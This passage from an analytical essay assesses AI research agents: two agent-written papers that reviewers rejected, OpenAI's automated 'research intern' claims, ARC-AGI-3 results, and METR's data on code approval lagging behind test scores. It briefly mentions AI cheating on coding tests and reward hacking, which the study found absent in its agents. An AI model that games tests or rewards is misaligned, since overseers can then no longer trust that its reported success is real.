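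The agents did much worse once those hypotheses ran into trouble. They tested ideas on small samples they had picked or generated themselves, and both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent abandoned all six approaches it tried, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

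The agents did have an evaluator, a second instance of the model that reviewed each draft as a conference referee would. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the faults the human graders later criticised, but listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach.

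Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic reviewer could drive quick progress through RL. They also acknowledge that this reviewer was given only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and it would be useless for training because every attempt would earn the same reward. So it is unclear which premise failed. If the reviewer was sound, the agents had a usable test but couldn't find a result that passed it, which means premise 2 failed. Otherwise, they had no adequate test, and premise 4 failed.

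Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. Conferences also often reject papers written by people. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. But the two AI-written papers scored far below the threshold for acceptance, and the automatic reviewer also rated them inadequate, so bias is unlikely to account for the whole result.

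In a run on the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own coding software failed in similar ways. It did find real data to test its ideas on, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more resources would have changed the main results. That is plausible for the agents that left most of their money unspent, but less so for this one.

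The agents were also fairly honest. The team found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted. Their failure therefore differs from the cheating seen on coding tests.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a more optimistic account of AI research. It reports that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

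The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. However, among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a brief clarification or a rescue from a dead end, so this figure doesn't measure how much the interventions contributed to the success.

An automatic classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so the measurements may cover it least well.

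OpenAI's claim is consistent with the rejection of the two papers, because the company claims success only on well-defined tasks. It writes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, the kind of work at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. The company's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would require much more of what premise 4 assumes.

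### Is the gap narrowing?

The results on ARC-AGI-3 and on research are harder to reconcile. Astra explored unfamiliar games efficiently and worked out their rules, while the research agents abandoned promising ideas too soon and then kept working on poor ones. Differences between the models may partly explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the research question and scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness, so a model that does much better at the games might also do better at research.

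Feedback may also matter. Completing a level shows that an agent has understood something about the game. A failed experiment is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the experiment may have been too small to support it. The research agents often concluded that the hypothesis was wrong when the experiment was too small. Giving Astra unpublished research questions would help to separate these explanations.

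On unfamiliar games with an exact but hidden test, AI systems went from almost no success to human-level efficiency in about six months. The trend in software is less clear. In METR's 2026 study, newer models tended to score higher on the tests and have more of their code approved by maintainers, but approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence that the gap was widening, and there was no sign of it narrowing. The difference isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out.

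There is no comparable trend for research. Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs without reasoning produced worse papers than their main runs. This suggests that better models will help, but the main runs still ended in clear rejections. OpenAI's rising success rates come from tasks whose outcomes a classifier could determine, so they can't show whether performance on work without a clear outcome is improving at the same pace.

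These studies also can't isolate the effect of trial and error, because the models are trained by imitating human text as well as by RL, and they work inside software that people designed. METR suggested in 2025 that training on automatic tests might make models better at what the tests cover than at everything else. This would explain code that works but has poor documentation. But the same fault could come from instructions that were unclear about a project's standards, and METR thinks better prompts might fix much of it. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, only one with RL on coding tests, and have maintainers review the code each produces.
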